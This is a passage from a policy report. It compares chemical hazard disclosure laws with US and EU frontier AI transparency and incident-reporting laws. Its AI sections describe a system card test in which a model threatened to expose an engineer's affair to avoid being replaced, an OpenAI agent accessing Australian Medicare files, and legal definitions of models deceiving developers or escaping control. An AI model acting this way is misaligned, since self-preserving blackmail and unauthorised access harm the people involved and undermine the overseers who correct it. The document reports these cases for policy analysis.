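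Both sides of the comparison are uncertain. To support the benefits of disclosure, EPA cites a 2025 review by Boyce and colleagues of research on teaching people about disasters in advance. They found that any such education improved people's knowledge and intention to act, and that more intensive training had a larger effect. But a training session is very different from a database that few people will open. In the earlier experiment with TRI data, virtually nobody acted even when researchers mailed them the figures. An online database probably prevents accidents mainly through reporters, campaigners and officials, and the review provides no evidence on how well that works.

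### How the access rules changed

In 2013, after the explosion in West, Texas, President Obama ordered federal agencies to improve the safety and security of chemical plants. The EPA's response has passed through three rules and a new proposal:

| Year | What the public could get | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Anyone could ask a plant for information on its chemical hazards and receive it within 45 days | The EPA rescinded this before it took effect |
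| 2019 | No right to request information from the plant, but a public meeting after certain accidents | The EPA restored a narrower right to request information in 2024 |
| 2024 | People living, working or spending significant time within six miles could ask the plant, and anyone could use an online tool | The tool went offline in April 2025, and plants have until May 2027 to comply with the request duty |
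| 2026 (proposed) | An online tool with limited searches and no map, and no right to request information from the plant | Not final by early October 2026 |

The 2017 rule was the most open. It would have required plants to advertise, for example on their websites or social media, that information was available and how to request it. The EPA wanted communities to be able to protect residents and emergency workers. It also cited two studies suggesting that information about local chemicals made property markets work better, because buyers could take the hazard into account.

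In 2019 the EPA reversed this, saying that the 2017 rule had "underweighted security concerns". It relied on the Justice Department's report from 2000. The EPA argued that people could get the material anonymously, and that seeing it all together might help someone understand a plant's vulnerabilities better than seeing the separate records would. The officials who wrote the 2017 rule had access to the same report, so the reversal reflected a different judgment about old evidence rather than a newly discovered danger.

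The 2024 rule tried to limit access to people with a reason to know by letting only those within six miles of a plant request information. The EPA chose six miles because the danger zone extended no farther than that in 90% of worst-case scenarios for toxic chemicals. In the other 10%, some people inside the danger zone would have no right to ask. Plants would also have to keep a record of each request for five years. This dealt with the Justice Department's objection to anonymity, but it could discourage residents from asking if, for example, they had a relative who worked at the plant.

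The EPA launched its online Public Data Tool at the same time. It contained most of the information in the RMPs except the offsite consequence analyses, which remained in the reading rooms. The tool ended the restriction that had begun in 2001, but the EPA took the tool down about 13 months later, in April 2025.

Chernila and Pacenza cite a March 2026 explosion at a Valero refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, as an example of the removal's effect. The refinery's plan was no longer online, which they say left neighbours and emergency workers without access to it. State and local officials with access to the RMP database could still have shared the plan with emergency workers, so the removal probably affected residents and reporters more.

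### The 2026 proposal

In February 2026 the EPA proposed to end the duty to answer requests and to provide information through the online tool instead. For each facility, the tool would give:

- the names of its regulated chemicals and their safety data sheets
- its accident history
- whether its own staff would respond to a release, and how it would notify people
- the name and telephone number of the local emergency planning committee
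- the dates of planned emergency exercises.

People could search only by county or facility name, and there would be no map. Plants would no longer have to provide information in other languages or share their reasons for rejecting certain safety recommendations.

In some ways, the proposal is more open than the 2024 rule. A resident seven miles from a plant could look the plant up without giving it her name. The tool would also be useful where the local committee had stopped working, since residents would at least discover the problem when nobody answered the phone.

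The same openness makes the security argument for the proposal rather weak. The EPA would replace requests from identifiable local people with anonymous access for anyone in the world, which the Justice Department had warned against. Removing the map and the wider searches would slow someone who wanted a national list, but the facts would still be online.

These limits could be a bigger problem for residents. EPA says a county search would let people find facilities they didn't know about. But someone who lives two miles from a plant in the next county would not find it by searching their own county, though they would probably notice it on a map. In a very large county, a resident might have to check a long list of addresses to find the few that matter to them.

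The argument about cost is simpler. Answering requests would cost firms about $12.8 million a year, and one government website could replace thousands of replies. Chernila and Pacenza calculate that this comes to $1,112 for each of 11,510 facilities, which they consider negligible for companies with billions of dollars in revenue. That is fair for a large refinery, but the program also covers small farm suppliers.

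The EPA also asked for comments on taking the tool offline permanently. That would satisfy firms that worry about crime, but the EPA acknowledges that removing the tool might violate the Freedom of Information Act. Under that act, agencies must post records that people have requested at least three times and are likely to request again.

Commenters struggled to judge the changes to the mapping tool because it had been offline for ten months when the EPA published the proposal. People who had never used it could not try it to see what they would lose.

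The comment period closed in May 2026 with about 31,000 comments, according to the law firm Spencer Fane, which expected a final rule late in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). The Office of Management and Budget's federal regulatory agenda lists the rule at the proposed stage, and the EPA had not issued a final rule by early October. Until it does, the 2024 rule stands. Plants have until 10 May 2027 to comply with the duty to answer requests, according to *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, from the legal bulletin Mondaq.

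### What the record of attacks can show

The best evidence on attacks comes from a 2021 study by Iaiani and colleagues, who collected reports of deliberate acts against chemical plants. EPA reports that they documented 84 incidents in the chemical and petrochemical industries. None was a terrorist attack on a North American processing plant after the 1970s. The count excludes pipelines and transport.

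The EPA has sometimes made the broader claim that the industries now covered by the program had suffered no "intentional events" of any kind since the 1970s, as in its summary of the case for the 2024 rule. The fire at West, where the company had filed an RMP, may be a counterexample if the federal explosives bureau was right that it was arson. But nobody has shown that it was terrorism, so it doesn't contradict the narrower claim.

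The agency also says the research shows that available information did not contribute to crimes. A list of incidents can't show this unless the researchers know what the attackers had read. Public reports might also leave out plots that the police stopped early.

Still, the absence of terrorist attacks tells us something about how common they are. If attacks happen independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is

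P(none) = e^(−*rt*)

If attacks happened once every 13 years on average, there would be only about a 5% chance of going 40 years without one, so we can be fairly confident that they were rarer than that. But if they happened once every 50 years, the chance of seeing none would be about 45%. The record is therefore compatible with a small risk of a very serious attack.

This record is much weaker evidence about whether publication would increase the risk. For most of the years since 1999, the public could not get worst-case distances online from the government, and for more than two decades the EPA restricted the rest of the plans too. There might have been no attacks because the restrictions worked or because hardly anyone wanted to attack a chemical plant, and we can't tell which from the record.

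The 13 months when the online tool was available provide little evidence about whether publishing hazard information helps attackers. If the tool had doubled the rate from one attack every 50 years to one every 25, the chance of seeing no attack during those months would have fallen only from about 98% to 96%. The tool also left out the worst-case distances, which were the Justice Department's main concern.

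The TRI is better evidence because the public has had its data since 1989. If simply naming plants and their chemicals greatly increased the risk of attack, we might have seen some sign of it by now. This makes it hard to defend hiding that basic information, but it leaves the case for restricting worst-case distances largely untested.

EPA's 2026 proposal includes restrictions partly for security reasons, but the agency says it is "not aware of any new data" linking the publication of sensitive RMP information to more crime or deliberate releases. The Justice Department's report was a forecast made in 2000, and Chernila and Pacenza point out that both terrorism and the internet have changed a great deal since then. The forecast may still be right, but after 26 years the government should have more evidence to offer.

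Investigators could improve the evidence by recording how attackers chose their targets and what they had read, in failed plots as well as successful ones. But with so few cases, finding a pattern could take decades.

### Texas withholds its inventories

States hold another set of records, the chemical inventories that plants file each year under EPCRA. Texas used to release them to people who asked. In 2014, about a year after the explosion in West, Attorney General Greg Abbott decided that the Department of State Health Services had to withhold them from the public. He relied on a state security law that bars disclosing the location of certain materials likely to be used in weapons.

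His concern was partly different from the Justice Department's. Terrorists had used ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser that exploded in West, Texas, to bomb a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, so a thief might want to know where it was stored even if he had no interest in attacking the site. But farm suppliers advertise their fertiliser to customers, and EPCRA already lets a firm keep the storage location within its site confidential, so it isn't clear how much the decision would have hindered a thief.

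Abbott said residents could still drive around and ask companies what chemicals they had. Residents also kept their federal right to request the chemical inventory of a plant they could name. Both options work best for someone who already suspects a particular site.

The decision was an even bigger obstacle for journalists. A reporter who wanted to know which other Texas towns had large stocks of ammonium nitrate near a school would have needed the inventories for the whole state. She would have searched them for the most dangerous sites, as the security argument assumes an attacker would. Texas could not give her the inventories without making them available to an attacker too, but withholding them made it harder for anyone outside government to identify other towns at risk of an explosion like the one in West.

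## What must frontier AI developers tell the public now?

Under the laws on frontier AI, large developers must publish how they manage the most serious risks and a summary of their tests of each new model, but they report incidents only to officials, in confidence. None of these laws requires anyone to notify the people exposed to the hazard.

### Which developers and which dangers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Everyone who develops one has some duties, with heavier ones for "large" developers, whose corporate group earned more than $500 million in the previous year. New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53's definitions.

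The three laws are about catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

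Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of the following:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

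Only the last of these covers a near miss, whereas a chemical plant must report a large enough leak even if it hurts nobody.

If an intruder used a developer's model to attack a hospital, and the attack seriously injured 30 patients by delaying their operations, the developer would probably not have to report it. The injuries would be too few to meet the threshold, and the model would not be acting without human oversight, because the intruder would be directing it. The second reason would apply even if 60 patients were injured.

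### What goes on the website

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it identifies and limits catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities count as dangerous, the safeguards that follow, and the risks from models the company uses internally. The law lets each developer choose its own thresholds but requires it to follow its framework. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

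The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly more demanding than California's law. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The difference in wording may matter little, but it gives New York's attorney general a better argument against a vague framework.

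Developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller frontier developer's report only has to give the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. None of these items requires the developer to disclose a hazard.

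A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, say how far outside evaluators were involved, and describe what else it did to follow its framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these summaries in a machine-readable format, which should help researchers compare many models at once.

A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others. It can train a model, test it and use it internally for months without publishing a report, even if the model has internet access.

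### What only officials receive

A large developer must send state officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services in California, a new office within the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the state's emergency management agency in Illinois.

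All three laws exempt these summaries and the incident reports from public records requests. Under EPCRA, by contrast, the written follow-up to a chemical release is a public document. The California Legislature justified the exemption by finding that the reports could contain information that would threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The Justice Department made much the same argument about worst-case chemical releases. The argument is persuasive while attackers could still exploit the flaw a report describes, but the exemption has no end date.

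California gives developers 15 days from the day they discover an incident to report it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. By comparison, the EPA expects a chemical plant to make its first call within 15 minutes.

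None of these reporting periods starts when the incident happens. If a developer took three months to discover that its model had escaped its control and injured someone, it could report the incident to California three and a half months after it happened without missing the deadline.

California, New York and Illinois must each produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. The first is due in January 2027 in California, in January 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois. The reports go to the governor and legislators, and would not identify which company's model was involved in an incident. A hospital could therefore read that two incidents had occurred without learning whether either involved the model it uses.

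New York's new office can consider requiring developers to publish more, including information after a critical safety incident.

Members of the public can report incidents to all three states, but the states don't have to review those reports or tell the public about the reports they receive from developers. SB 53 guarantees delivery of a notice only to a developer's own staff who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. The developer must display a poster for them, or send them a yearly letter, explaining their right to report dangers without retaliation.

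A city could not easily fill this gap by ordering frontier developers to warn residents about catastrophic risk. SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how those developers manage such risk, and this would probably include an order to warn residents.

### Penalties

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to publish required documents, reporting an incident late, making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk or breaching its own framework. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same two limits for Illinois. For a company that only just qualifies as a large developer, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

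In California and New York, these fines apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law but not face them. Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, whereas private parties can also sue to enforce Proposition 65.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. No court has yet decided whether this is true. SB 53 leaves a developer's duties under other laws in place, so such a case doesn't have to rest on SB 53 alone.

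### What developers can black out

The states let a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

AI developers can withhold much more than EPCRA's trade-secret rule allows, since that rule covers only a chemical's identity, and they don't need anyone's approval to do so. If a company removes a test method from its transparency report and cites public safety, readers can't tell whether publishing the method would have helped an attacker or embarrassed the company.

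*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large developers. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and show the auditor unredacted versions of the documents it has published. The developer can require the auditor to read the documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

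The auditor checks compliance with the section of the act that contains the redaction rule, so it could report that a developer had redacted too much. But even the state's emergency agency and attorney general are entitled only to the redacted report. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, though neither may have a financial interest in the other and the payment can't depend on the result.

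An audit also tests whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, but following them may not make the model safe. A developer whose framework set a very high threshold for dangerous abilities could pass every year.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act (2024) covers more models than the state laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning risk large enough to affect the whole EU market, if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The threshold in the state laws is ten times as high. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

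Most of what a developer writes under the act goes to the AI Office or to companies that build on the model, but the developer must publish a summary of the model's training data. The summary is useful to a novelist who wants to know whether the model was trained on her books, but it contains little information about the model's hazards.

Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries of these only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Signatories have two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for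 other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The hospital attack could qualify in Europe, because the act counts a single death or serious injury that a model causes directly or indirectly. The report would still go to officials rather than patients.

The act requires direct notice to non-users in one case. An organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to help make certain decisions about people, such as whether to hire them, must tell those people it is doing so. This duty covers decisions about known individuals, not a model's wider dangers, and the EU has postponed it to December 2027.

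### The duties side by side

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that creates no legal duty to tell the public anything. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

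| | Published | Officials only | Incident deadline | What the developer may withhold | Direct notice to exposed people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Framework; report on each released model | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | None |
| New York, RAISE Act (January 2027) | As in California, plus a state list of large developers | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | As in California | None |
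| Illinois, SB 315 (January 2027; framework and audits from 2028) | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | As in California, but the auditor sees the full text | None |
| EU AI Act and code | Training-data summary; summarised safety documents where necessary | Full framework, model reports, incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards | None for model hazards |
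| White House accord (voluntary) | No legal duty | No legal duty | None in law | No legal rule | None |

### Could Washington override the states?

The New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect yet, and Congress could override them. New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Between those dates, the White House published a framework for national AI legislation that called for a "minimally burdensome" standard.

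President Trump had already ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could displace a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. The president can order federal lawyers to sue a state, but he can't repeal the state's law by executive order.

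Pressure can change or stop a state law without a court ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's act, and before any judge had decided the cases, the state replaced it with a law based on notices. In Utah, a Republican legislator proposed that large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state senate after the White House wrote to the senate's majority leader that it was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter probably contributed, though senators may have had other objections.

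The biggest threat to the disclosure laws was the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026. It would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

The bill's prospects have changed since October. In November, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January 2027. On 19 November the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released a summary of a new version that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that she had not published the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version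 would also expand incident reporting, but that Trahan's Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

On 5 November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, which takes over the work of the task force on state laws, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law at the start of December.

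Federal officials may also be learning about models in private. In September a nonprofit watchdog sued the government for records of what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models, according to *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* (Berg, 2026). If the watchdog is right, the public can't see the rules of that review or its results.

### Inside a system card

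A developer can meet the duty to publish a transparency report by including the required information in its system card, which describes a released model's tests, capabilities and safeguards. A typical card from a leading developer reports whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer, how often it refused dangerous requests, and how it behaved when testers gave it a chance to cheat or deceive. It usually also lists the outside groups that tested the model.

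Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) was about 120 pages long. In one test, the model played an assistant at a fictional company and learned from emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair. According to the card, Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the result showed that this behaviour was possible, not how often customers would encounter it.

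A system card covers one release, while a risk report also covers other models, including those the company uses internally, and presents the company's argument about how much danger remains with safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's own safety rules, commits it to publishing risk reports regularly. In some circumstances, the policy also requires outside experts to review a full or minimally redacted report and publish their assessment. This gives readers an outside opinion on material redacted from the public version. Anthropic can change these commitments because they are company policy.

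Neither kind of document has to include an estimate of how likely a model is to harm a particular reader. A card might show that a model solved 70% of a set of hacking exercises. To estimate the risk to a hospital from that score, someone would need to know how many people might misuse the model, how often the safeguards would stop them, and how well the hospital had protected its computers. The developer could estimate only the first two.

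### How complete are they, and who reads them?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored major AI companies on 100 measures of openness. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed some of their measures, so the fall may overstate how much more secretive companies became. The index also covers subjects such as training data, which matter less to someone a model might endanger. But the gap between 95 and 14 is too wide to blame on the scoring, so companies' disclosures varied widely just before SB 53 took effect.

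No published study seems to have examined how many people read frontier system cards, who they are or what they understand. The closest evidence concerns the shorter model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Liang and colleagues examined about 32,000 of these cards in *What's documented in AI?* (2024) and found that authors were least likely to fill in the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. They also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and downloads of those models then tended to rise. This suggests that some people who choose models read the cards, or at least like to see one, but it isn't evidence of whether non-users read them.

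Few non-users are likely to read a system card. At 400 words a page, a 120-page card would take more than three hours to read at 240 words a minute, and the next model's card would take about as long. People also have to look for a card published on a website, and few looked up right-to-know information even when it concerned factories in their own county.

The cards do reach intermediaries. News organisations around the world reported the blackmail test in 2025, many within days, so millions of people probably heard about one dramatic page of a document they never opened. Reporters had good reason to choose that page, because a table of results on biology questions makes a worse headline and takes an expert to interpret, even though it could matter more to public safety.

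Researchers could test what people learn from a card without waiting for better data. They could give the same card to a hospital's security manager, a local reporter and a patient, then ask each what the model could do, how likely it was to affect them and what they would do next.

### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, gained access to files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

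The government therefore heard from OpenAI between ten and 40 days after the company knew, depending on the day in August, and at least ten weeks after the access. Only then could the government act on OpenAI's report by looking for the weakness, checking what the agent had reached and deciding whether anyone needed a warning. OpenAI's delay could also hold up any such warning. Australian privacy law requires an organisation that holds personal information to notify people if a breach is likely to cause them serious harm, but the organisation can't do this until it knows about the breach.

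SB 53 would probably not have made OpenAI report any faster. Access to files is a critical safety incident only if it causes harm on the scale the law describes, involves a loss of control that injures someone, or involves a sufficiently dangerous deception of the developer. If the episode had qualified, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovery to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. The law would have required OpenAI to tell an Australian authority only if someone was in imminent danger and that authority was the appropriate one to tell.

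### Astra reaches "Critical"

OpenAI told the public about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability before it released the model. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that Astra would reach "Critical", the highest level in its safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached this level for cybersecurity. It began releasing Astra to selected organisations two days later.

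SB 53 requires a developer to publish its risk summary by the time it releases a model, so both announcements came earlier than required. The first gave the public 27 days' notice of a possible danger, and the second gave two days' notice of a confirmed one.

A bank with a large security team could use 27 days to install overdue software updates, restrict access to important systems and practise restoring its data from backups. A small clinic might have nobody to do this work. Its patients could read the same announcement, but they couldn't update the clinic's software or find out whether anyone else had.

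"Critical" described what the model could do without restrictions. OpenAI made the public version refuse advanced hacking requests and limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers, so the risk to any clinic depended on how well those restrictions worked. A clinic manager who read the announcement on 1 September would have learned that the hazard had grown, but not which of her systems to fix first.

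## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI, and which do not?

AI legislators can learn most from chemical right-to-know laws about how people respond to hazard information. Few people will look up a hazard, but many more will act if somebody tells them directly what to do. The lesson about overwarning applies only if a new law copies the incentives that caused overwarning in California. Chemical laws are a poor guide on security, because a detailed account of what a model can do might help an attacker much more than a list of chemicals would.

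Nearly all of this is inference. Studies of AI disclosure have mostly measured what companies publish, not what readers learn. The closest thing to an experiment, which used rewritten model cards on Hugging Face, looked at people choosing a model rather than people a model might harm.

### Who is downwind of a model?

System cards are even easier to ignore than the TRI figures that researchers mailed to households, because nobody mails system cards to anyone. The discouraging half of the lesson depends only on readers being busy, and many people who might read about AI hazards are. The encouraging half comes mainly from the Garden Grove evacuation, where officials knew which streets were in danger and residents could protect themselves by driving away.

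An AI model's hazards aren't confined to a neighborhood, so a developer can't draw a six-mile circle around it, as the EPA did around chemical plants. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out that computing, unlike pesticides and buildings, crosses geographical boundaries.

People aren't all equally exposed, though. Suppose two clinics share a building, and only one still uses an old remote-access program with a serious flaw. An attacker on another continent who uses a model to exploit the flaw endangers only that clinic's patients. Their exposure depends on the software their clinic runs, and the software's maker can often reach its customers even though no census lists them. For other dangers, there is no such customer list. If a model helped someone release a dangerous virus, practically everyone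 would be exposed.

The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, defends chemical disclosure by arguing that localities and individuals react more efficiently when they know more about the risks. An individual can do much less about the risks of an AI model. The first clinic's manager can install an update tonight, but her patients can't. Bommasani and colleagues note that people have no meaningful way to opt out of AI's effects on society once its use is widespread. A patient could keep a paper list of her medicines in case the clinic loses its records, which is worth doing but protects her far less than driving out of range would protect someone from an explosion.

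Detailed instructions therefore suit the people who run computer systems. The public needs something much shorter, but it isn't obvious what it should say. Meehan (2023), in *Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability*, cites hazardous chemicals as a precedent for disclosure laws but doubts that transparency achieves much on its own. She argues that legislators should ask people what they want to know about AI before deciding what companies must tell them.

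### What would replace pounds released?

The TRI gave each factory a figure in pounds that reporters could rank, investors could compare, and managers could try to lower. Pounds were a poor measure of danger, though Brookings' *Is Sunshine the Best Disinfectant?* warns that any measure of toxic risk would be politically controversial and scientifically debatable. A pound of benzene is at least the same thing at one refinery as at another.

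AI developers can report only test scores. One might report that its model solved 70% of a set of hacking exercises, and another that its model solved 50% of a harder set. A reader can't tell from these scores which model is more dangerous, and both scores depend on the tools and number of attempts the testers allowed. A regulator could make every developer use the same exercises, but it would have to replace those exercises as models improved, so scores from different years would be hard to compare.

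Even a common test would measure only the hazard. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay that applies the history of environmental health regulation to AI, describes four steps that a 1983 National Academy of Sciences report set out for federal agencies. An agency identifies a hazard, estimates how harm changes with the dose, estimates how much people are exposed, and combines these into an estimate of the risk.

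System cards concentrate on the first step. Companies seem to publish least about exposure. In the 2024 transparency index, major developers averaged 47% for openness about risks but 15% for their models' effects after release, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Some of the missing information may not exist. *AI Regulation*, a law review essay, lists information that nobody can collect as one of the technical limits of disclosure rules. For example, a company that lets anyone download its model can't count the people who later use it to attack a hospital.

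Reporting releases in pounds had another advantage. A factory gains nothing from solvent that evaporates from an open tank, so its managers could often lower the figure without making the product worse. Hacking ability, by contrast, can help sell a model. Customers will pay for a model that is good at finding flaws in software because they can use it to repair their own programs, so a company that ranked first in hacking ability might advertise its rank.

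### Five firms instead of 20,000

A ranking also means less when there are few firms to rank. About 20,000 facilities report to the TRI, while Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) expects SB 53's main duties to apply in practice to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The true number may be somewhat higher, but it is still far smaller than the number of facilities in the TRI.

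With so few firms, researchers would struggle to repeat the studies that linked falls in share prices to later cuts in emissions. Suppose newspapers shamed two of the five, and those two then improved the most. Chance alone would produce this result one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two firms from five. Shareholders may not be able to react either. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) pointed out in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* that OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies and disclosed less about their finances and operations than listed companies.

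In other ways a small industry is easier to watch. One reporter can read five system cards, and a regulator can get to know each company. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating the large developers as companies, as American law often does in finance and insurance, instead of setting rules for each model. Public notice could likewise cover how a company guards and tests all its models, including those it hasn't released.

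### Will developers warn too much?

Frontier developers don't face the private lawsuits that lead Californian businesses to overwarn. At present they have more reason to say too little.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) raises the concern that a duty to disclose test results could deter some developers from testing rigorously. A developer that ran only easy tests would have fewer alarming results to publish. Proposition 65 deals with this problem by putting the burden of proof on the firm.

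Legislators could copy that rule and require developers to warn people unless they can show that a model is below a dangerous level. Some developers would then probably do what Vermont Soap did and warn about everything, because it is hard to prove that even soap is harmless, and a general-purpose model has far more uses.

If six developers each released six models a year and sent a notice with every one, a hospital's security manager would receive 36 notices a year. Perhaps two would call for urgent work, and she would have to find them among the rest. A better rule would require a notice only when its readers had something new to do. But the effect of repeated warnings was largely a guess even for chemicals, so nobody can say how many AI notices would be too many.

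### Harm without an accident record

The EPA can count chemical accidents across the country, but no comparable record exists of catastrophic AI harm. In late 2025, CalMatters still described loss of control over an AI system as largely hypothetical. The Medicare episode in Australia was real, but far smaller than the catastrophes the state laws define.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that frontier AI is safe. About four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT, and if catastrophes happened once a decade on average, there would still be a 67% chance of seeing none in that time. The early years are also weaker evidence than the later ones, because the models were less capable. Kolt (2024) argues that high-impact AI risks are hard to predict because technological progress is hard to predict, and that new abilities can emerge without warning.

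Reports of near misses could fill part of the gap. The AI Incident Database contained more than 2,000 reports when Kolt and colleagues wrote about it, but it covered tangible harms from deployed systems and left out near misses and vulnerabilities. Kolt and colleagues want developers to report these too, as airlines do. The state laws currently cover only one kind of near miss.

Companies can also know about a hazard before anybody gets hurt. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont noticed that low doses of the chemicals now called PFAS seemed to enlarge rats' livers. According to the forever chemicals essay, the company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up. Bommasani and colleagues similarly report that ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty.

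These cases are a good reason to require developers to disclose their internal findings before there is an accident record. They are less useful for predicting how accurate those findings will be. The physics of the atmosphere stayed the same while ExxonMobil's forecasts came true, but a small change to an AI model can alter how safe it is, so a test result from March may not describe the version people are using in June.

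### When the description helps the attacker

The TRI's long record without any clear sign of attacks is reassuring partly because the information can help an attacker choose a target but doesn't give him the means to attack it. Someone who reads that a factory holds chlorine still has to get into the factory and break a tank.

Some facts about AI models are similar. Someone who reads that a model can break into hospital computers still needs access to the model and a way past its safeguards. But a full account of how the model was tested might include the instructions that got past those safeguards or describe an unfixed flaw in hospital software. An attacker could use either from anywhere, and could exploit the software flaw without the model.

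The harm could also spread beyond the model described in the report. Bommasani and colleagues note that a method of defeating one language model's safeguards can often defeat those of many others. A developer that published such a method could therefore weaken the security of its competitors' models as well as its own.

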